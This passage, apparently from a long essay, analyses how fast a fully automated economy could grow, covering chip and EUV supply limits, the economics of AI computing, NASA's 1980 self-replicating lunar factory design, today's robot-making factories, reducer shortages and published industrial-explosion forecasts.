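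Much of the disagreement is about timing. An economy that had been growing for years in the right proportions would have plenty of optics factories and people or robots trained to run them, which today's economy lacks. Some of those who worry about chips accept this and still expect fast growth overall, but they think the shortage might appear after the first doubling or not until the fourth. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the early years of an industrial explosion than to set its final speed. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the specialised suppliers could grow if AI did all of their engineering, which nobody has shown.

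### Making do with worse chips

An automated economy could also use older production processes. EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but the processes that do not need it might be fairly easy to expand. Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in DUV machines, which the industry has used for decades. This option depends on whether AI would still be worth running on the chips that DUV machines can make.

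Suppose a company wants to replace office workers with AI. A server with eight current AI chips costs about $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking. It can perform up to 30 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second). In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that one petaflop/s is plausibly enough to match the human brain. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a server can run all the time, so replacing one worker takes about 0.23 petaflop/s of continuous computing. One server would therefore replace about 130 workers (30/0.23).

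If each worker's labour is worth $60,000 a year, the server produces $7.8 million of work a year and pays for itself in about three weeks. Chips that give less computing for the same money lengthen the payback time in proportion:

| Computing per dollar | Workers replaced by one server | Capital per worker replaced | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 130 | $3,300 | About 3 weeks |
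| Ten times worse | 13 | $33,000 | About 6½ months |
| A hundred times worse | 1.3 | $330,000 | About 5½ years |

For comparison, the United States has a little over $200,000 of business equipment, buildings and public infrastructure per worker. Computing would add less than 2% to that with today's chips and about 16% with chips ten times worse, so the optimists' claim that computing is a small share of capital would still roughly hold. The claim would be false with chips a hundred times worse, because the computers would cost more than everything else combined.

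Making chips without EUV can reduce performance by far less than a factor of a hundred. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made from 2020 on a 7-nanometre process without EUV, performs 16-bit calculations at about a third the speed of its successor, the H100. The middle row of the table therefore looks fairly pessimistic for a well-designed chip made with DUV. But the A100 also uses high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, so returning to its process would not avoid shortages of either.

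On the same estimates, even a few EUV machines might print enough chips to replace a large number of workers. Suppose an AI chip needs 20 EUV exposures, each wafer holds 60 chips of which 60% work, and a machine averages half of its rated 220 wafers an hour. One machine could print about 1.7 million working chips a year. At 16 workers per chip, that is enough to replace nearly 30 million workers, and ASML now sells more than a dozen such machines every quarter. The memory would need additional exposures, and other products also compete for the machines, but the number of EUV machines would hardly be the main obstacle to replacing office work.

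All of these results depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and Carlsmith's plausible range for it spans four orders of magnitude. If matching a person took 100 petaflop/s instead of one, today's best server would replace only 1.3 workers and take five and a half years to pay for itself. With chips a hundred times worse, the payback time would be more than 500 years, and the fallback would be worthless. If matching a person took only a hundredth of a petaflop/s, even those chips would pay for themselves in three weeks. The server's 30 petaflop/s is also a peak that real programs rarely reach, which could easily double or triple every payback time. And an estimate of the brain's computing power does not show whether anyone has software that can do a person's job with that much computing power.

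The table leaves out electricity too. This matters little for current chips, since a server draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers. If chips were a hundred times worse in energy use as well as cost, each worker replaced would need about 9 kilowatts around the clock. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $6,400 a year and lengthen the payback time from five and a half years to about six. Supplying the power would be a larger problem, because replacing 100 million workers would take over 900 gigawatts, nearly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

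Older chips would make fast growth easier, but people would still be needed to make them. DUV machines also contain Zeiss optics and need engineers to install and repair them. ASML's trouble with its machines from the 1990s suggests that old technology can become harder to reproduce as the people who understand it retire. An automated industry that used older processes would have simpler machines to copy, but it would still have to learn to make them or keep receiving chips from people who could.

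## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team tried to specify a whole industry that could copy itself, including a plant to make its own chips. The team designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories using lunar soil and sunlight. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) includes the design as part of a longer study of automation.

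The main attraction of self-replicating machinery was that it would save on transport costs. At a workshop in 1979, a NASA working group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon after landing 100 tonnes of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while machinery that first multiplied itself would take less than 20. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, liked the idea and believed that engineers could develop such machines in a decade or so. The leaders of the 1980 study wanted to avoid the subject because it was controversial, but Frosch came in the third week and insisted that they include it. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) then formed their own team, with about seven weeks left to produce a design.

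### The seed and its first copy

The team settled on a seed of 100 tonnes, partly because NASA could plausibly have landed that much and partly because some of the equipment would not work well on a smaller scale. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for its contents:

| Part of the seed | Job | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, level the ground | 4.4 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
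| Chemical plant | Extract elements and make process chemicals | 15–76 |
| Parts fabrication | Cast and finish parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | Put machines together, move and mend them | 6–7 |
| Central computer | Control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply electricity | 22 |
| Radio beacons | Help robots find their way | 1 |

The total is between 63 and 146 tonnes, so the figure of 100 tonnes is a rough approximation. The team estimated the power requirement at 1.7 megawatts, with a range of 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts.

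After landing, robots would put up a small solar array, place the first radio beacons and level the site. Five paving robots would then melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Other robots would move the computer to the centre of the floor, raise the solar canopy, and install the chemical plant and then the rest of the factory. After a year, the factory would be a disc 120 metres across.

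To make more machinery, the mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and tip it into hoppers. The chemical plant would separate the minerals and treat them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and silicon. A casting robot would shape plaster moulds, furnaces would fill most of them with molten aluminium, and lasers would trim the castings. Assembly robots would build machines from the parts, and mobile robots would install the machines at the edge of the disc. The factory could keep growing outwards, or build a complete second seed and send it to another site.

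*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, assumes that an average part weighs 100 grams, so a 100-tonne factory has about a million parts. To cast them all in a year, the casting robot would have to make a mould every 30 seconds without a break. The team considered this feasible because most parts would be simple and the robot would have patterns for about a thousand common ones.

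The team assumed a rate of one copy a year and designed the factory around it. This is a working year, which equals two calendar years in the study's growth table. On that schedule, with the first working year spent on setup, there would be 512 factories after 20 calendar years. If each machine started helping with the next copy as soon as it was finished, the doubling time would fall to about 0.69 of a working year, giving about 12,000 factories over the same period.

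### How the team estimated closure

The team aimed for more than the 90 to 96% closure of the earlier space manufacturing studies. Freitas and Merkle describe the goal as 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, including chips made on site. The team was less strict about control and would have accepted a factory that people operated from Earth.

It started with materials. For each chemical element, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of machinery:

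*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract, which the team took to be 93%. For example, if an element makes up 1% of the machinery and 0.1% of the soil, *R* is about 11. Since the same soil can supply all the elements in turn, the scarcest one determines how much the factory has to dig.

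Freitas and Zachary (1981) applied this method to three lists of materials. A factory that used all 84 elements common in American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A list of 28 elements, based on average American consumption, reduced this to 1,631 kilograms, and the lunar factory's list of 18 reduced it to 45. But all three could exceed 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, because machines consist mostly of common elements such as iron and aluminium. Nearly all the extra soil is needed to supply small amounts of rare elements. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% closure and import the rest.

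Using few elements made full closure look possible, but with little hydrogen to spare. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix, assumes the factory digs 4,000 tonnes of soil a year. That soil would yield only about 200 kilograms of hydrogen, which the factory needs for water, ammonia and several acids. The planned uses take up 95% of it, leaving 5% for leaks and other losses. The team admitted that a major leak could put the whole factory at risk and suggested, among other remedies, sending small amounts of hydrogen from Earth.

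An industry could supply all its own materials much more easily on Earth, where water is plentiful and mines can work ores in which the rare elements are already concentrated. The lunar calculation therefore probably overstates how hard this would be there.

### Electronics and precision parts

Showing that a factory can make all its own parts is much harder, and the team did not do so. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* says that this would require listing every part in the factory and finding a way to make each one, which would probably take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. The team argued instead that most machines consist of common parts such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and that four processes could make most of these: plaster casting, laser machining, extrusion and the deposition of metal vapour. This makes closure of parts plausible, but some important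 parts are exceptions.

Precision parts are one exception. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, while good ball bearings need accuracy of around a thousandth of a millimetre. Lasers could make the castings more accurate, but the factory would also have to make the instruments to measure the result.

The design is weaker on electronics. The team suggested ways to refine silicon for chips to 99.9999999% purity but had not investigated them thoroughly. The main table gives the chip plant's mass as 3 tonnes, while the appendix gives 7 tonnes with a power supply of 20 kilowatts. A single ASML EUV lithography machine weighs more than the whole seed.

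Parts like these make up the last few per cent because they weigh little, and they are the hardest to make because they need many processes that the rest of the factory doesn't use. A factory might have to add, and then copy, tonnes of specialised equipment to produce a few kilograms of chips a year.

Measuring closure by weight understates this difficulty. A factory that makes everything except its chips might score 99%, yet it could not produce a working copy of itself on its own. Making the chips could also take more engineering than making everything else.

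### The arithmetic of imports

Suppose that a lunar factory reaches 96% closure. Each 100-tonne copy then needs 4 tonnes of parts from Earth. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, which means building 1,023 copies, so the imports come to

4 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 4,092 tonnes.

For a space agency this would be an excellent result, because it would put more than 100,000 tonnes of industry on the Moon while launching about 4% of that mass. But the imports double each time the number of factories does. The tenth doubling needs 2,048 tonnes of imports, and an eleventh would need 4,096, more than all the earlier doublings combined.

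If suppliers on Earth could send only 100 tonnes a year and the factories doubled once a year, growth would run into that limit fairly soon:

| Closure | Imports per copy (tonnes) | Imports for ten doublings (tonnes) | Doublings before imports exceed 100 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 | 4 |
| 96% | 4 | 4,092 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,023 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 102 | 10 |

Each halving of the imported share allows one more doubling before the limit, so going from 90% to 99% closure, which might take decades of engineering, delays the limit by about three years. Once the limit is reached, growth is linear, at 25 factories a year in the 96% case, and a supplier could stop it altogether by withholding the imported parts.

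The factories would also need imports after they stopped growing. If a tenth of their machinery wore out each year, 1,024 factories at 96% closure would need about 410 tonnes of imported parts a year to stay the same size. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) includes a similar calculation for a settlement that makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year. Producing all its finished equipment locally cuts the settlement's continuing imports by 84%, but it still needs to import 10 tonnes of process materials and about 6 tonnes of other supplies each year.

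Stockpiling could help, since chips are light and last for years. People could send 4,000 tonnes of parts in advance, and the factories could complete ten doublings without further deliveries. But people would still have made those parts, and the factories would need more once the stock ran out.

### What people have built since

NASA never funded the lunar factory. The team had proposed to develop it in four phases, which are a useful way to judge later machines:

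- In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, and the copy then has to do the same.
- In Phase B, the robot also assembles other useful products.
- In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and has to make all the parts itself.
- In Phase D, it receives only ores and soil.

The closest thing to Phase A is probably a set of modular robots that engineers at Cornell University demonstrated in 2005. Each module was a 10-centimetre cube that could swivel along a diagonal and attach itself to other cubes with electromagnets. A stack of four cubes built a second stack in about two and a half minutes, using new cubes that people supplied at fixed points. The robots copied their own structure, but they built it from cubes that already contained a motor, magnets and a processor.

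The RepRap 3D printer, which Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath around the same time, is an attempt at part of Phase C. It can print copies of its own plastic parts from raw plastic, but its owner has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the new printer by hand. The Cornell robots could assemble themselves but could not make their parts. A system that combined both abilities would still need imported motors and electronics.

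Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on these missing parts. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he argued that a printer able to make motors and control electronics would come close to proving that a machine could copy itself. His *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) describes work on printing electric motors from basic materials. He has proposed vacuum tubes for the electronics, which need far less delicate manufacturing than microchips.

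### Later designs for the Moon

Some researchers have proposed starting with much less than the NASA team did. The first machines would be simple, mostly controlled from Earth, and unable to copy themselves completely. Each generation would then make a larger share of the next, until the industry no longer needed imports. In one simple model from the 2010s, 12 tonnes of equipment grows to 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots, over about 20 years. With 41 tonnes from Earth and faster manufacturing, it could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. In that case only 0.1% of the final mass comes from Earth, so the industry would have to make almost everything it used during most of its growth. The plan doesn't require solving every problem before the first launch, but the parts that are hardest to make would still have to be either imported or made on the Moon.

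*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) presents a smaller, 20-tonne factory that needs 2 megawatts of electricity, about six times as much per tonne as NASA's design. Nuclear fission would power it through the two-week lunar night, but the factory would also have to obtain its nuclear fuel from the Moon. The design needs material from asteroids as well, because lunar material alone is not enough for full closure. The general advice is to prefer simple machines over sophisticated ones, because each sophisticated component adds to what the factory must be able to make.

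Elon Musk said on an earnings call in August 2026 that SpaceX would also build factories on the Moon, with the help of robots. The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk* reports that the factories would make solar panels and radiators for satellites that run AI. Both are heavy and relatively simple, so producing them on the Moon makes sense. The processors would presumably still come from Earth. SpaceX has not published a detailed plan for the robots.

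### The two missing technologies

The robots in NASA's design dig soil, dissolve minerals, pour metal and bolt parts together, all of which people could already do in 1980. Nothing in the design depends on molecular machinery, so if it could work, production without people does not require molecular nanotechnology. The team made a fairly good case that the factory could find its materials, but the design assumed two technologies that did not exist.

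One was machine intelligence, because nobody in 1980 could write software that would run the factory, work out why a machine had failed and repair it without help. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. The companion chapter *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions* listed learning, hypothesis formation and advanced robotics among the technologies that missions between 2000 and 2010 would need. Software has since improved greatly at the first two, but robots would still have to do the physical work reliably.

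The other was a chip plant small and simple enough for the factory to copy. Such a plant has become harder to design, at least for a factory that has to produce modern AI hardware, because a chip in 1980 had tens of thousands of transistors and an AI processor now has tens of billions. Even if the team's 7-tonne plant had worked as planned, its chips would have been useless for running today's AI models.

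A factory that only has to copy itself can avoid this problem by using simpler electronics. With vacuum tubes or basic chips, it might reach full closure without anything like TSMC's supply chain. An AI system that depended on such a factory for its own hardware could not use these simpler electronics, because it would need many powerful processors to run. It could import them, as a lunar factory might, but the people who made them would still be part of its improvement loop.

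## Robot factories in 2026

The robots in NASA's lunar design would have had to build more robots without help. Some factories on Earth already use robots to make robots, and parts of these factories run for long periods with nobody on the floor. Engineers call this lights-out manufacturing, since machines can work in the dark. But a factory that runs unattended for a weekend can still depend on people to design its products, deliver its materials and repair its machines.

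### FANUC's robot-making lines

The best-known robot factory belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, machine tools and the electronics that control them. FANUC first ran unmanned machining at night in 1980, according to a company profile (FANUC, 2024). In 2002 it introduced robot cells, in which robots load and unload a group of machine tools. These cells could run for 720 hours without people.

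Some accounts apply that figure to the whole business. Machine Design's *Barely There* repeats an estimate that FANUC's factory builds 50 robots in 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days. The output estimate is far out of date, because FANUC's two robot factories can now make a combined 15,400 robots a month, or about 500 a day. The 30-day figure is true of the cells, but FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* mentions unmanned nights and weekends only for machining, the cutting of metal parts to shape.

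FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that has made robot parts since 2018. Robots use electromagnets or suction to pick raw pieces of metal out of disordered bins. In each of 13 cells, four to six robots find the pieces with cameras and load them into four to six machine tools. A large robot then holds each part while a small one removes the rough edges, and driverless vehicles carry the work between stages. A conveyor takes the parts to the robot factory next door.

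Small stoppages are the main threat to unattended running. If a camera fails to find a part, the cell repeats the step instead of waiting for a person. The cells also need enough material to last until someone returns. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) credits the 720-hour system partly to the equipment that stores and delivers its material. FANUC still finds visual inspection and screw inspection difficult to automate.

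Assembly is harder than machining. *An Innovative Automatic Assembly System* (Sakakibara, 1996) described a two-armed FANUC robot that built small robots, using force sensors and 3D vision on its wrists. Large numbers of robots now assemble other robots in FANUC's factories. An automatic system then moves each finished robot to a test area, where the robot runs continuously before inspection and shipping.

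FANUC also makes an unusually large share of its robots' parts. Its amplifier lines are automatic from circuit board mounting to testing, and FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a motor parts plant that is automatic from material supply to shipping. But FANUC lists no factories for steel, chips, bearings or reducers (the gearboxes in a robot's joints), so it presumably buys most of these.

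People also help build the machines that make the parts. The motor parts plant uses rows of FANUC's own Robodrill machine tools, and workers assemble the spindles of those tools alongside robots. They also assemble heavy units of the moulding machines that make plastic parts for the robots. Copying all of FANUC's industry would therefore require those workers, even if robot assembly needed none.

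Getting a line to run unattended takes years of engineering. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a plant that makes cabinets for robot controllers. The plant opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation, but frequent small stoppages slowed it down. For a second building in 2011, engineers changed the layout and gave the robots cameras. They revised the design again in 2016 and in 2022, when they replaced some troublesome cables with wireless devices and automated the cleaning of the dies. The goal in 2022 was still only to run the equipment for long hours "with minimal staff".

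Maintenance is easy to overlook because few people do it at any one time, but the work is highly varied. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes visiting a FANUC factory with rows of untended machines and seeing only one worker, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment. FANUC can perform more than 17,000 types of repair and stocks 3.4 million spare parts of 18,000 kinds. Many of these are for customers' machines, including models that FANUC no longer makes. A robot might learn any one repair fairly quickly, but a factory without people would need robots that could do thousands of them and also fix faults that nobody had seen before.

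### China's humanoid plants

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, started making humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) for industrial work at a new plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The plant finishes one every 10 minutes and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year, according to company figures reported in Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Robots were already making robots at FANUC in the 1990s, although an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*, presents the Liuzhou plant as the world's first factory where they do so.

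UBTECH's own Cruzr robots work with human operators to unstack parts, load them and carry them around the plant. Final assembly also uses robotic arms, manipulators and rotating workbenches. Rzeczpospolita adds that each finished humanoid is tested for more than four hours and then passes through a tunnel where cameras check for badly fitting parts. In these reports the humanoids mostly move things, and neither report describes them connecting wires or fitting gearboxes.

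The planned output also suggests that the plant is not meant to run unattended. At one robot every 10 minutes, making the planned 10,000 takes about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days. An unattended plant running nonstop at that rate would make over 52,000 a year. The plan may allow for stoppages and a slow start, but the planned output looks much like that of a single daily shift with people present. It is also well above demand, since UBTECH sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

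A plant in Foshan, set up by Leju Robotics and the manufacturer Dongfang Precision, has a similar target. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* reports a rate of one humanoid every 30 minutes, with each robot going through 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps. These are also company figures. A photograph in *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online, shows staff testing the robots.

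### How reliably the robots work

Output figures are weak evidence of how much of the work robots do. Better evidence would be a robot's speed compared with a person's, its error rate and how often someone has to help it, but Gasgoo reports none of these for the Cruzr robots in Liuzhou. The best outside assessment is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. In it, Denain and Rivière (April 2026) judged that most humanoids could not do much useful work and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. They assessed the market rather than measuring robots on a factory floor, and newer robots may be better.

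Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* reports that Yaskawa, another Japanese manufacturer, has a new factory where AI-equipped robots assemble others of the same kind. The factory entered full operation in July 2026. If a robot fails to fasten a screw, it can try again on its own, which has reportedly raised the success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this figure.

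The improvement matters because small errors accumulate. If a product has 100 screws and failures are independent, a 99% success rate per screw means only 37% of products have every screw fastened correctly, while a 99.9% rate raises that to 90%. Even 99.9% would be too low for a month without people. A station that fastens a screw every 10 seconds attempts about 260,000 in 720 hours, so around 260 would fail. To expect only one failure, it would need a success rate of about 99.9996%. A line can keep running by setting faulty units aside, but a person or a more capable robot has to repair them later.

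Flexible parts are harder for robots to handle than screws. Yazaki, a Japanese maker of car components, still relies heavily on manual labour to assemble products containing cables, according to News On Japan's *Yazaki Opens Physical AI Research Hub*. The company is testing a robot that picks components out of a container and changes its grip if an attempt fails. It is also recording how skilled employees use their arm muscles, partly to pass on techniques that experienced workers have developed over many years. The head of its innovation centre said Yazaki does not currently aim to replace people in manufacturing completely.

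Robots could save a great deal of labour without eliminating the need for people. If a robot needed three minutes of help every hour, one person could look after up to 20 robots. Production would still stop if that person went home, so the remaining help matters more to whether production can run without people than to a company's costs.

### How fast robot output is growing

Denain and Rivière also estimated how quickly the world could make more robots. They assumed that human engineers and workers would run the expansion, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. Their estimates for 2025, with the yearly growth that each doubling time implies, are:

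| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |

The humanoid figure is the least informative about future growth because output started from almost nothing. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a projection Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. The count also depends on what qualifies as a humanoid. UBTECH alone reported selling 16,123 in the first half of 2026, but about 15,200 of them were smaller than full size.

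Robot arms do most of the work in today's automated factories, and FANUC alone has the capacity to make about a third as many as the world produced in 2025. Production may have grown faster since then. According to official Chinese figures reported in Rzeczpospolita, China made 635,000 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, almost 29% more than a year earlier. However, China must be counting a broader category of robots than Epoch does, because its seven-month total exceeds Epoch's estimate for the whole world in a full year.

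Demand for robots could rise suddenly if they learned to do most manual work. To see how production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier shocks, mostly from wars. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it, so the yearly growth factor rose about 2.2-fold. For Soviet tanks it rose from 1.32 to 1.91, or about 1.4-fold. In most of the comparable cases the increase was between these two, but it was much larger for American synthetic rubber and somewhat smaller for the recent expansion of small attack drones.

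For robotic arms, this method raises the annual growth factor from 1.09 to between about 1.5 and 2.4, so output would double every 10 to 20 months instead of every eight years. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types of robot in general and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds. Governments in wartime could order whole industries to change what they made, but robot companies could not. On the other hand, the market for a robot that could replace most manual workers might be much larger than any in these examples.

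Robot output cannot rise far above its current trend until new factories open. A robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or probably 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, building a robot factory takes two years or more. American companies could save time by converting existing car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months.

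### The shortage of reducers

A factory also needs parts. If the world makes *S* units of a part each year and every robot needs *n* of them, manufacturers can build at most *S*/*n* robots a year, and the part with the lowest limit sets the total. Denain and Rivière found that for humanoids this part is the reducer. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can move a heavy limb.

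Humanoids use three main types of reducer. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six, mostly in weight-bearing joints. It makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and each humanoid needs four. Current production of either type is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. Production of the third type, the strain wave reducer, is enough for about a million.

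Planetary reducers and another part limit production at the same level, so doubling the supply of planetary reducers alone would not allow any more humanoids to be built. Doubling the supply of both would raise the limit to a million humanoids, at which point strain wave reducers would also run short. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would run short next, at 1.25 million. Most other parts are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras the world already makes.

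The practical limit is lower than 500,000, because building that many humanoids would require the entire supply of precision reducers. Industrial arms also need these parts, including arms that might help build humanoids. More dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies followed this approach, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

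Reducer production should still be much easier to expand than chip production. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with companies' existing plans. They think output could plausibly increase 10 to 30 times after a large rise in demand, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

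### Forecasts for 2030 and the people needed

Denain and Rivière combined these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. They chose that date for illustration and did not predict that robots would be capable enough by then. In the scenario, the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030 would be:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very difficult |
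|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, possibly 20 million | No figure given |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid forecast allows only about two years of full-speed production, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

They also estimated how many people it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year. They based the estimate on RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility, and assumed that it would reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. Making 10 million a year would then require about 110 million square feet of factory space, about as much as 20 of Tesla's largest plants. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

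The staffing estimate is probably optimistic. It is based on battery and car factories, while RoboFab plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that density, the floor space in the estimate would need nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's plans imply a higher number but expect larger factories to be more efficient. These figures exclude the people who make parts or materials.

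Assembling a humanoid would take little labour even at the highest figure, 800,000 workers. Each worker would make about 12 humanoids a year, or about one a month. With 120,000 workers, each humanoid would take about three working days of one person's labour. A robot that could do everything an assembly worker does would therefore do as much work as its own final assembly took within a month, which is much less time than it takes to build another factory.

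### Skill, parts and time

Robots could therefore take over final assembly without making output grow much faster. At 10 million humanoids a year, replacing every assembly worker would free at most about 800,000 people, and China and the United States could probably hire that many anyway. The supply of reducers would still limit output at the same level. Robot skill on the assembly line matters a great deal for the production claim but much less for the growth claim.

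Wiring, visual inspection and repair seem to depend mostly on skill. People do these jobs with ordinary tools, so they require no new materials or processes, and better software could in principle spread to every suitable robot at once. Some robots might also need better hands or touch sensors. Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by redesigning products, as FANUC did when it removed cables, but they can't do this for every fault in an old machine. Repair will probably take the longest of the three to automate, because the robot first has to work out what is wrong.

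Making more reducers, factory buildings and machine tools also takes labour, but skill alone would not be enough to make them quickly. To double its output, a reducer maker has to install more grinding and cutting machines, which someone has to make first. Skilled robots could work through the night and shorten construction, but the builders would still have to wait for equipment and then adjust it until it makes parts accurately.

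Liuzhou's test takes four hours even if a robot supervises it, but a plant that finishes six humanoids an hour can keep up by testing 24 at once. This takes more floor space and adds a delay of a few hours, which is trivial compared with the months needed to build a factory. But working in parallel can't solve a shortage of reducers, because every additional line needs its own supply.

A robot industry could avoid some of the shortage by making fewer humanoids. Factory floors are flat, so robots can use wheels instead of legs, which removes the hip, knee and ankle joints and the reducers in them. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved precise work with simple grippers, so many jobs may not need hands with dozens of actuators. FANUC's machining cells already run for a month using robotic arms and driverless vehicles, without humanoids.

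## A fully automated economy built with today's factories

A robot factory would still run short of reducers even if robots did every job in it. But if robots could do every job in every industry, they could also build the machines that make reducers, and the steel mills and power stations those machines depend on. Growth would then depend on how quickly today's kinds of machines can make more of themselves.

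Two recent estimates suggest that such an economy could double in about a year. One is from Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). The other is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, who summarised his calculations in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder's figure is for an economy that has already shifted towards the industries that fast growth depends on, and he expects the first doubling to take several years. Both estimates assume AI that can do all the work, but neither requires new manufacturing technology. If they are right, the growth claim is false, and the production claim is true only in the sense that ordinary factories would have to run without people.

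### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems can observe and advise them as they work. AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. They estimate that this would double the output of the average worker and that better-run firms would triple output on top of that. People who had lost office jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

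The tenfold figure is probably too high. The third part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses official US data in which a factory at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between factories to things AI could fix, such as poor management, so fixing them would raise output by less than 20%. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since a firm can also get more from each worker by adding equipment. But ten times the output would need roughly ten times the materials and a lot more machinery, which is another problem with the tenfold figure.

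In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories would make parts for one another's machines, so together they could reproduce the whole set without any single robot having to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, since most equipment is designed for human bodies, but other shapes would probably replace them as engineers redesigned the equipment.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar put it last because they expect ordinary machines to eventually reach a maximum speed, and smaller things are generally faster to build. In their account, nanotechnology would speed up an industrial explosion that had started without it.

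### How long the first doubling might take

Forethought estimates the first doubling time of the robot stage in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The essay gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since a single large carmaker sells far more than $2.6 billion of goods a year. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about 2.1 years to produce the value of its own capital.

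Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this doubling time. Construction delays and the cost of labour would lengthen it, while running factories day and night would shorten it. They think AI management could also cut it by a factor of two to four. They end up with about a year or less, but the adjustments are mostly guesses. The method also counts everything that manufacturers make, including food and medicine, as if it could become new factories.

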